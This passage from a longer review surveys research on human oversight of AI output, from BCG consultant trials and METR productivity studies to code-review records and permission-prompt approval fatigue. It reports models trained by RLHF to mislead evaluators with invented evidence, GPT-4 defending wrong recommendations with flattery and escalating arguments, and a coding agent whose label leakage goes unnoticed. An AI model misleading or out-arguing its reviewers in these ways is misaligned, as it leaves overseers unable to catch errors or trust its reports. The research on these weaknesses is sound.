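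As AI improves, people will more often be the weaker partner. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear, estimates the shortfall of human-AI teams, compared with the better of the two working alone, at g = −0.35. The uncertainty range overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so this doesn't prove that the shortfall has grown. According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal JAMA argues that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together, so physician supervision might make some care worse. That conclusion concerns average performance, and a reviewer who lowers the average slightly could still be worth having if they catch the rare error that would do the most damage.

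### Work that looks finished

In most of these experiments, people judged one short answer at a time, but agents produce long pieces of work in which an early mistake can affect everything that follows. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company work on a data-science task with a coding agent. The participants had 30 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

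The task, which came from a real hiring assessment, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, and the instructions said so. Working on its own, the agent typically made up a rule for who counted as having left, based on some columns of the data, and then trained a model to predict the result from the same columns. Such a model can reach an accuracy of over 90%, but it has only learned to reproduce the agent's own rule, a mistake data scientists call label leakage.

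Fifteen participants submitted a trained model, and 11 of these models contained the leak. None of the 11 participants noticed it. They included four of the six who rated their own expertise as high and seven of the nine others. The error is hard to catch partly because it makes the results look better. A reviewer has to know that such high accuracy is suspicious and then trace how the agent constructed the label.

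Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but understood less of what they submitted. Human involvement, rated on a five-point scale, had a correlation of −0.59 with completeness and 0.73 with understanding. Experts more often than novices broke the task into steps, questioned the agent's assumptions and ran out of time. The four people who reviewed the agent's work most critically were all experts, and their work was on average 16% complete. Two novices submitted complete work but could not answer any of the questions about how it had been done.

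Ma and colleagues also conclude that participants who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Those who left the implementation to the agent scored an average of 52% for validity, and those who steered it themselves scored 62%. With so few people, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. Also, anyone who ran out of time before training a model could not have made the leakage mistake.

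Participants who reported more trust in AI beforehand were more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no more valid or complete. Reading the output did not reliably help. One designer admitted they could not "really pick out issues" but kept reading. Two others had the agents check the work, and both submitted complete solutions that still contained the leak.

The participants also reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without AI help. Seventy percent noticed that the analysis wrongly left out people who had not adopted the tool being studied. Nobody noticed that the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the actual correlation was about −0.005, which is practically zero. Participants were much better at finding errors stated in the text than errors they could find only by comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. The difficulty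 of finding the second kind limits any review of long documents, whoever wrote them, but a reviewer who did the analysis is more likely to know the numbers already.

### Answers trained to win approval

The leak in the data-science task happened to be hard to see, but training could also make errors harder to see. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a reward model to imitate people's ratings of outputs and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve of a convincing mistake, the language model may learn to make its mistakes more convincing.

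Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge the outputs of two small models. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from before or after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

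The training made evaluators approve more outputs, but the outputs were correct barely more often than before. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, on questions where the model was wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
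| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the model was trained with the reward model built for the question task, evaluators' verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. Evaluators had not just become more lenient. Nor had they become lazier, since they used all the available time on the questions and wrote slightly more tests for the programs. When the trained model defended a wrong answer, it invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. Its programs became harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote, although they failed the full set.

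Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable during training. The reward model never received the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When they repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness.

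The critics repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not test the new model's answers on people. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend their design as realistic. They say that many companies cut long inputs to save computing power and that human raters have no time to check long documents. But the original paper did not mention these conditions and presented its set-up as standard practice. The paper is better evidence of what training can do when neither the model nor the rater has the facts than of what training usually does.

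The critique concerns how the models became persuasive, and the evaluators' mistakes are informative whatever the cause. The evaluators had the whole passage, but at about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) it was far too long to read in three minutes. They accepted most of the wrong answers once the arguments for them had improved. They also judged a fixed text, whereas in a conversation a model can produce new arguments when a user objects, as some management consultants found when they challenged GPT-4.

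## Field experiments with professionals at work

Those consultants worked at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global management consultancy that has hosted two large experiments on professionals' use of AI. Both experiments randomly assigned participants to work with or without AI, so they can show whether people do better or worse with a fallible assistant than alone.

### Eighteen tasks that GPT-4 could do

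The experiment in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* is the better known of the two. Its 758 participants, about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level, each set aside five hours in May or June 2023. They had reasons to try hard, since the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that counted towards their annual bonus and supervisors learned who was in the top 20%.

The researchers randomly assigned 385 consultants to product development and 373 to a business case. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. One group then continued without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on writing good prompts.

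The consultants in product development had 90 minutes to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. Their 18 tasks included proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments, and writing a press release. The researchers checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on this kind of work.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
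| Average quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time taken to reach the last task | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |

Both AI groups did better work, did more of it, and took less time. But these tasks have no right answers, so the gain in quality depends on the graders, who were business students. When design students with experience of footwear rated the creativity of single shoe ideas, the gain was 12% to 14%, compared with 30% to 34% in the main analysis. When three of these design students graded answers to all 18 tasks, the gain was 36% to 39%.

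The study treats this agreement between different graders as strong evidence that AI-generated text had not fooled them. But all the graders could have rewarded the same polish. Better spelling and grammar did not explain the gain, but good organisation might explain part of it, which would fit the smaller gain for single ideas.

Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that AI helped weaker consultants most, with scores rising by 31% in the lower half and 11% in the upper half. These figures compare consultants' scores using AI to their earlier scores without it, so they exaggerate the difference in how much AI helped each half. Some consultants were in the lower half because of a bad first attempt and would have improved anyway. An extra point on the first task predicted less than a fifth of an extra point on the second, so much of the gap in scores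 between the halves would probably have closed without AI.

### A case that GPT-4 got wrong

The other 373 consultants advised a fictional clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The consultants had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. They had up to an hour to write a 500- to 750-word note recommending a brand and suggesting how to improve it.

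The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews showed that the conclusion it suggested was wrong. Someone who gave GPT-4 the instructions, the data and the interviews would get a wrong recommendation. The researchers adapted the case from one BCG uses in job interviews, then tested and revised it until consultants could solve it but GPT-4 could not without a lot of guidance.

Of the 129 consultants working without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of the 119 who had GPT-4 alone and 60% of the 125 who had GPT-4 and the prompting overview. The average loss of 19% reported in the study's abstract is in percentage points. The share of wrong recommendations more than doubled, from 16% without AI to 35% across the two GPT-4 groups.

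Unlike the physicians' trial in Pakistan, this experiment shows that people would have done better without the assistant. Harvard Business School's account attributes the result to overreliance, since similar consultants in the group without AI were able to solve the case. The time consultants spent on the case supports this explanation. Those without AI spent an average of 38 minutes, those with GPT-4 spent 31, and those who also had the overview spent 26. BCG does not reward speed within a deadline, so most of them could have used the remaining time to reread the interviews.

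The researchers scored each consultant's final recommendation, but not whether it matched what GPT-4 had told them. The 65% of AI users who were right may have overruled a wrong answer, steered GPT-4 to a right one, or solved the case themselves. Calculating the measures of appropriate reliance used in laboratory studies requires knowing which of these happened.

The study shows that AI can help with some realistic tasks and harm performance on others. No consultant did both the shoe tasks and the clothing case, so the study does not show how well a person who meets both kinds of task can tell them apart. It also suggests that an AI system's excellent work on neighbouring tasks can lead people to trust it too much, but it did not test this by varying what people had seen GPT-4 do.

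Consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to recommend the right brand. This difference is an average over all three groups, so it may only mean that experienced consultants were better at such cases. In the mammography experiment, by contrast, experience helped mainly when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

The size of the loss is weak evidence about consulting in general, because it comes from a single case designed so that a particular model would fail. A different case might have produced a larger loss or none. A current model would probably solve this one, since combining a spreadsheet with a few pages of notes is now routine work for AI agents. The study notes that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model appears.

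### Better prompts and worse answers

The prompting overview improved the shoe work by about 0.2 points out of 10, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In the clothing case, consultants who received the overview were right 10.6 percentage points less often than those who had GPT-4 alone.

That second difference is significant only at the 10% level, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.10. A standard calculation from the published counts gives a plausible range for the true effect from a 1-point benefit to a 22-point loss. The evidence that GPT-4 with the overview was worse than no AI is much stronger.

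If the effect is real, the overview may have made people readier to use GPT-4's answers without helping them see which ones were wrong. That would explain why the overview helped where GPT-4 was good and hurt where GPT-4 was bad, and why the group finished the clothing case about five minutes sooner. Alternatively, better prompts may have produced more convincing wrong answers. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it tested training in how to prompt GPT-4, which is a different skill from checking its work.

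### What a manager would see

A consultant's note usually goes to someone who has not done the analysis, so the researchers asked BCG consultants and business students to rate how clear, persuasive and coherent each note was, without telling them the right answer. The table gives approximate scores out of 10. Scores for the AI groups are the averages without AI plus the study's estimated effects.

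| Group | Right recommendations | Coherence when right | Coherence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60.0% | 7.4 | 6.8 |

Wrong notes written with AI scored higher for coherence than right notes written without it. A manager who chose the more coherent of two notes would therefore tend to pick a wrong AI-assisted note over a right unaided one. The scores for wrong notes are rough because there were only 105, but in both AI groups the improvement over unaided wrong notes was statistically significant.

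Coherence was a poor guide to correctness even among consultants without AI. Their correct notes scored only 0.6 points higher for coherence than their incorrect ones, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. With GPT-4 alone, the difference disappeared.

Suppose scores in each group follow a normal distribution and a manager approves every note that scores at least 6. The manager would approve about 6 wrong notes out of 100 written without AI, and about 27 out of 100 written with GPT-4 and the overview. More errors alone would have raised the number to about 15, and the better writing accounts for the rest. Of the approved notes, 12% of the unaided ones and 36% of the AI-assisted ones would be wrong, hardly better than if the manager had approved notes at random.

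The graders could reasonably give a high score to a note that recommended the wrong brand, because it could still be better in most other respects. Half of the assignment was to suggest ways of improving the chosen brand, and the scoring guide rewarded detailed plans, which GPT-4 was good at producing. To find the error, a manager would have to check whether the interviews supported the choice, however well the note read.

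Some managers instead respond to AI use with general suspicion. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and only 24% of those who had. Managers who applied the same suspicion would have caught many of the errors in the clothing case, but they would also have rejected most of the better work on the shoe tasks.

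### Arguing with the model

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo and colleagues, examines what happened when some consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation. Walsh describes a typical escalation in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. When a consultant asked for justification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 replied with more statistics and arguments for the same conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort without changing the recommendation. Further challenges brought a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and emotion.

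GPT-4 would, for example, apologise for an error and describe it as minor, or display calculations that looked precise. It would agree with a consultant's point and then use "we" to present the recommendation as a joint conclusion. A consultant who tried to test an answer therefore got more and more material supporting it, all from GPT-4 itself.

Reports of the study give three figures for its size, which seem to count different things. Stackpole (2026), writing in *Harvard Business Review*, gives 244 consultants, which matches the number who had GPT-4 for the clothing case (119 without the prompting overview and 125 with it). Walsh gives 72, the number of consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output. Skills4Good AI, a company that sells training in checking AI output, gives 132, the number of attempts those 72 consultants made to validate it.

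On this reading, about 30% of the consultants with GPT-4 challenged it, nearly twice each on average. Walsh also reports 4,339 prompts. An average of 18 across all 244 consultants is more plausible than 60 across the 72, because AI users took about half an hour on the task. The other 172 consultants may not have checked anything, or they may have checked the answer against the interviews on their own, which the conversation would not show.

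A related analysis sorted consultants by how they worked with GPT-4. According to Fortune (2026), 27% handed over the whole task, while 14% used GPT-4 only for chosen parts and kept control of the rest. The largest group worked with it throughout, and MIT Sloan describes these consultants as sometimes taking its advice and sometimes pushing back. Overreliance in this experiment therefore went beyond copying the first answer, since many consultants had a long exchange with the model and could have come away believing they had checked its work.

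Downes (2026) objects, among other things, that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the clothing case may not have a correct answer, in which case GPT-4 was merely defending a reasonable position. The second objection is a fair worry about business cases in general, but in this case experts largely agreed on the answer, even though it is a matter of judgment. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% chose the same one of three brands, while guessing would have led only about a third to do so.

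Downes's remaining objection is stronger. A model asked to validate an answer will naturally give reasons for it, as a person would. Many of the consultants' challenges were requests for clarification or justification, and a longer defence is a reasonable response to those. It becomes a problem when a consultant points out a real inconsistency and the model explains it away.

The study also had no comparison group. Consultants chose whether to challenge GPT-4, so the conversations can show how it responded but not whether its responses made anyone more likely to accept a wrong answer. Walsh does not report whether the 72 who challenged it did better or worse than the others. It would also help to know whether GPT-4 defended right answers in the same way as wrong ones. If it did, consultants could not use a confident defence to judge whether an answer was right.

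Other models have the opposite fault. According to the University of Arizona's *Study*, a news release about tests of seven models, generative AI gives in when users mistakenly pressure it or argue with it. A reviewer therefore cannot take a model's backing down or standing firm as proof of whether it was right. Either response may depend on how the reviewer phrased the challenge.

Newer systems are probably at least as persuasive as GPT-4. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with laypeople, professional canvassers and champion debaters in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose and researched their issues in advance and could win £1,000. In one experiment, it was almost three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real charitable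 donations.

The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. The first stage of escalation in the consultants' conversations was similar, with each challenge bringing more statistics. But Hackenburg and colleagues studied contests of persuasion, while a consultant who questions an answer wants to know whether it is true. Their results show what current systems can do in an argument, but not how often they defend errors when someone reviews their work.

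Walsh reports the researchers' advice to check facts outside the chat and to have separate AI systems criticise the output. The first suggestion follows from the clothing case, where the evidence against GPT-4's answer was in the interview notes. The study did not test either suggestion.

### Doing work one cannot check

Consultants in the clothing case had the skills to find GPT-4's mistake, but those in BCG's other experiment attempted work that they could not normally do. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues set them data science problems that the firm would usually give to a specialist. Most had never written code.

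As in the other experiment, one group received ChatGPT, running GPT-4, with 20 minutes of training in how to use it. The control group received 20 minutes of training in Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and in other public resources. Each consultant then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three that tested coding, statistical understanding and prediction. Data scientists at BCG had designed the tasks with OpenAI so that ChatGPT could help a good deal but could not solve them without human input at several steps.

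The trial involved 986 consultants. The abstract gives a sample of 573, and the performance results come from the 487 who submitted work. About half the participants are missing from those results, which could bias the comparison if the people who gave up with ChatGPT differed from those who gave up without it.

Among those who submitted work, the ChatGPT group scored 49 percentage points higher in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction. In coding and statistics, consultants who had ChatGPT and already knew some coding did as well as data scientists working without AI, but a large gap remained in prediction. Overall, Wiles and colleagues could rule out that the ChatGPT group had matched the data scientists.

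The consultants did not seem to learn the subject by using ChatGPT. In a later test without it, the group that had used it did no better on technical questions than the control group. Wiles and colleagues compare ChatGPT to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that gives a person strength only while it is worn. This is a serious limitation for a reviewer, because a consultant may hand in good code without being able to tell whether the next piece is good, much like the novices who submitted complete data analyses they could not explain.

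The most important result for trust comes from Wiles and colleagues asking the consultants, before and after the experiment, to guess which problems ChatGPT could solve. After up to three hours of using it on hard, realistic work, consultants were more overconfident in ChatGPT than the control group, who had spent the same time without it, and worse at guessing which types of problem it could and could not solve.

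This is a reason not to assume that people learn the error boundary simply by using a system. Marvin's partners got a score after every decision, but a consultant with no training in statistics may never discover that an analysis was faulty. ChatGPT also helped greatly with the tasks, and the experiments on human projection found that people who see AI succeed at something hard for humans tend to expect more of it elsewhere.

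The consultants may have scored lower because practice made them more optimistic about every problem, not because they became worse at telling which problems ChatGPT could solve. General optimism would lower their score on a quiz with many problems that ChatGPT could not solve. Separate results for solvable and unsolvable problems would show which had happened.

### Developers who thought they were faster

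Programmers who know their own code well should be much better able to judge an assistant. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude models that were among the best at the time.

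Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but a developer who believed AI had cut the time by 20% would think the same task would have taken about 149 minutes without it.

The developers used fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent some of their time reviewing and correcting its code. Careful review may have contributed to the slowdown, because every rejected suggestion still took time to request and read. The developers misjudged how much the AI helped overall, but they may still have judged individual suggestions correctly.

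This mistake is easy to make because a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Even repeated use of AI therefore provides no direct evidence of the time it saves. Experts in economics and machine learning were also wrong, predicting savings of nearly 40%. The trial shows that even skilled people with plenty of practice can misjudge an AI tool's average value, and that their own reports are poor evidence of it.

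The slowdown could plausibly have been between 2% and 39%, and it applied to expert developers in large, familiar projects, where an AI tool could help least. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (between 38% less and 9% more). For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less (between 15% less and 9% more).

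METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without it. AI probably helped most on these tasks, so the trial would have underestimated its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who took part. Task times were also hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

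The original slowdown is therefore out of date as a measure of how AI affects programmers' speed, but the gap between their perceived and actual speed may remain. For example, a developer who is now 18% faster with AI but believes the gain is 40% would be right that it helps but would badly overestimate how much.

### What workplace trials add

These trials show how AI affects a whole piece of work, including how long people spend on it and how it looks to the next reader, which a laboratory study of single answers would miss. The clothing case also shows that professional skill and a bonus do not guarantee that people will look for a mistake, even when they have the evidence in front of them and time to read it. In the laboratory, lack of knowledge or interest might have explained the same result.

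Laboratory experiments still measure discernment better, because they record each person's decisions on many right and wrong outputs. A workplace trial could do the same by giving each professional a mix of tasks, without saying which ones the AI does badly, and recording the AI's answers. Comparing how often professionals relied on right and wrong answers would then show whether they could tell which parts of their own work the AI does well and which it does badly.

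No published field trial appears to have tested whether professionals can tell good suggestions from bad when using a model released in 2026. Both BCG experiments used GPT-4, and METR measured developers' speed instead. Better models make such a trial harder to run. If a model made a mistake in 5% of cases, 244 consultants doing one case each would encounter only about 12 mistakes, too few to measure how often people catch them. Researchers would need many more cases, or tasks designed to make the model fail. And as METR found, some of the people whose judgment most needs testing may refuse to join a group that works without AI.

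## Records and surveys of review in everyday use

The consultants at BCG used GPT-4 for a few hours, too short a time to show how a reviewer changes after hundreds of decisions. Ordinary work leaves longer records. On websites such as GitHub, programmers propose changes to shared code, colleagues review them, and the site keeps every verdict and comment.

### Reviewers who approve more as they gain experience

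*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin had written for open-source projects. Together they made 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025. Reviewers could approve a change, ask for corrections or only comment.

| Measure | First tenth of a reviewer's reviews | Last tenth |
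|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for corrections | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Among reviews that gave a verdict, the share of approvals rose from 71% to 88%. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between the first and second halves of each reviewer's reviews, with 52% of reviewers becoming more approving and 28% less so.

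Reviewers do not seem to have become more lenient towards all code. Yu and colleagues also collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes to the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' changes less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June, the approval rate for human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents. However, this comparison is by calendar month, because too few reviewers had enough data to compare by each reviewer's experience. Programmers may also have started giving agents more of the easy changes and keeping the hard ones, which would raise approval for agents and lower it for people. The agents' changes did not get smaller, but size is only a rough guide to difficulty.

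### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, with reviewers inspecting code less closely after many good experiences. This would fit Parasuraman's finding that people monitor automation poorly when its reliability never changes. But the reviewers may have correctly learned that the agents' code deserved more trust. The four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues could not measure whether the agents' code improved.

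Their main argument for habituation is not very convincing. They point out that comments fell as approvals rose, and fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates rose most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that someone who had simply learned to trust the code would approve more of it but inspect it just as closely. But a reviewer who approves a change usually has little to correct, so more approvals bring fewer comments whatever the cause. In the extreme case where approving reviews contain no inline comments and other reviews contain as many as before, the extra approvals alone would cut the average from 1.01 to 0.81, nearly the whole fall. A reviewer who finds fewer mistakes also has good reason to inspect less closely, because each minute of checking then catches fewer of them.

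The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of a reviewer's record to 13.5 hours in the second. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

Yu and colleagues report that approval rose with a reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the date, which is evidence against general improvement in the agents as the cause. But each reviewer gained experience as time passed, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, so the two effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have received better code as they gained experience, because some of them probably gave the agents their tasks and would have learned which tasks to delegate and how to describe them.

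Commenting has also declined on code with no sign of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with traceable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Habituation to AI code would not obviously explain the second decline on its own, but some of the other changes probably contained AI-written code that left no trace.

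### Why approval rates cannot show discernment

The dispute over habituation is hard to settle because an approval rate combines the quality of the work with the behaviour of the reviewer. Let e be the share of changes that are wrong, and let H and F be the shares of wrong and right changes that the reviewer rejects, as before. The approval rate is then

1 − eH − (1 − e)F

The record gives only this total, and many different values of e, H and F produce the same one.

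Suppose an agent submits 1,000 changes, 300 of them wrong, and a reviewer rejects 70% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The reviewer approves 650. Some months later, the same reviewer approves 725 out of 1,000. The table gives two possible reasons.

| Situation | Wrong changes submitted | Changes approved | Wrong changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 300 | 650 | 90 |
| Later, if the agent has improved | 150 | 725 | 45 |
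| Later, if the reviewer has become more lenient | 300 | 725 | 119 |

The approval record is identical in both cases, although the number of errors that get through halves in one and rises by about a third in the other. Nor could anyone work out from the record that the reviewer's d′ is about 1.4 throughout. To measure discernment, someone has to establish which changes were wrong without relying on the reviewer's verdict.

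### Reverts as a sign of missed errors

A revert, a later code change that undoes an earlier one, is one possible sign of a missed error. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used reverts to study a software company, with records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double each engineer's output of code changes.

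The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. Developers' own use of AI accounts for a rise of about 1.5 times, according to He and colleagues, who can't say how much of the rest AI caused.

Human review did not keep up with the volume of changes. The number of changes at the company grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. If these shares were measured from about the same date as the growth in volume, people commented on roughly two thirds more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes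 received no human review.

Despite this, reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that revert rates don't measure defects, incidents or how hard code is to maintain.

A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. A security flaw may stay hidden for years. If other programmers have already built on a faulty change, undoing it would break their work, so they are more likely to write a fix. The company's figures are consistent with this. At the level of AI use in April 2026, estimated reverts per developer were 1.4 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all changes and 2.6 times for bug fixes, so fixes made up a larger share of changes than before.

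He and colleagues could not tell whether those fixes repaired new AI-written code or old defects that AI had made easier to fix. They found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same code repository. They call this test coarse because it does not establish whether the fix concerned the same files. The flat revert share is therefore some reassurance about obvious failures but little evidence about subtle ones. It also depends on the AI reviewers' work, so it cannot show how well the human reviewers were doing.

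Another of the company's comparisons suggests that reviewers had not become habituated to AI code in particular. Among changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to final decision. The company's reviewers had too much to review, but they do not seem to have approved AI-written code with less scrutiny than other code.

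### How users question answers in conversation

Most people who use AI are not formal reviewers, and their checks leave fewer records. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for signs of checking in conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. They used a language model to classify 368,644 user replies to answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

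The wording of an answer had little to do with whether people questioned it. When the assistant expressed uncertainty, the ratio of requests for evidence to acceptances was only 10% higher, and the ratio of disputes to acceptances only 4% higher. Together, the answer features that Biswas and Lin measured predicted users' reactions barely better than chance (AUC 0.55). The topic, purpose and stage of the conversation predicted them slightly better (0.59). The study did not test whether assistants hedged more when they were wrong, so users may have been right to ignore the hedging.

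Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. This tenth included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, but only 5.2% of those about writing. One reason may be that a technical answer often fails visibly when the user tries it, while a weak paragraph does not.

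The answers often gave users little help in checking them. About 32% referred to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. A user could ask the assistant for its evidence, but it may only give more support for the same answer, as the consultants' arguments with GPT-4 showed.

The 28.7% figure alone is not evidence that users review answers well or badly. If the assistants were right 90% of the time, a perfectly discerning user would question only 10% of their answers, and a user who questioned 28.7% at random would miss most of the errors. Biswas and Lin did not know which answers were right. They also could not see checks made outside the conversation, so they would have counted someone who looked up an answer and found it correct as having accepted it without question.

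Researchers can ask about these invisible checks in surveys, but the results depend heavily on the question. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* reports that 66% of employees had used AI output at work without evaluating it. The University of Melbourne ran this survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries with KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI (Desmarais, 2025). In a survey of over 1,000 American workers by Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing CVs, 35% said they rarely or only occasionally reviewed AI output before using it (Trade and Industry Development, *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output*, 2026).

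Engineers described themselves as more careful. Allwork.Space's *86% of U.S. Engineers Use AI but Only 6% Fully Trust It* (2026) reports on a survey of about 400 engineers and students by Omni Calculator, a calculator website. Nearly nine in ten said they verified AI output. All three results could be true, because a person who usually checks may sometimes skip the check. None of them shows how thorough the checks were or whether they caught anything.

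### Approval fatigue

Users also review the actions of coding agents, many of which ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue. After enough requests, users click "approve" without looking closely at what they are allowing.

Users have little day-to-day incentive to check every command carefully. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and a careful check takes 20 seconds. A user who checks them all will spend more than five hours checking for each dangerous command, and every check interrupts the user's work. A single bad command could still do enough damage to justify those hours, but the user wouldn't learn this from daily experience.

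Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of such requests. Anthropic considers this a sign of reflexive clicking, but a perfect reviewer in the example above would approve 99.9%. Users do push back on some decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, although they may have preferred a different approach rather than found a mistake. The 97% also leaves out users who no longer see the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them.

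An experiment by Anthropic gives stronger evidence, because the company knew which command was dangerous. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with fatigue, but the report does not say that Anthropic chose the timing at random, and testers who got through many requests before the dangerous one may have been quicker to approve things from the start.

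To measure the testers' discernment fully, we would also need to know what share of safe requests they refused. If they refused 3%, the rate at which ordinary users reject requests of all kinds, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their c about 1.5, which is a very lenient criterion. The late drop to 5% could mean that they became worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, or only that they became more willing to approve requests.

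The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files or customers are at risk. Anthropic also published these results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

### Whether overseers lose their skills

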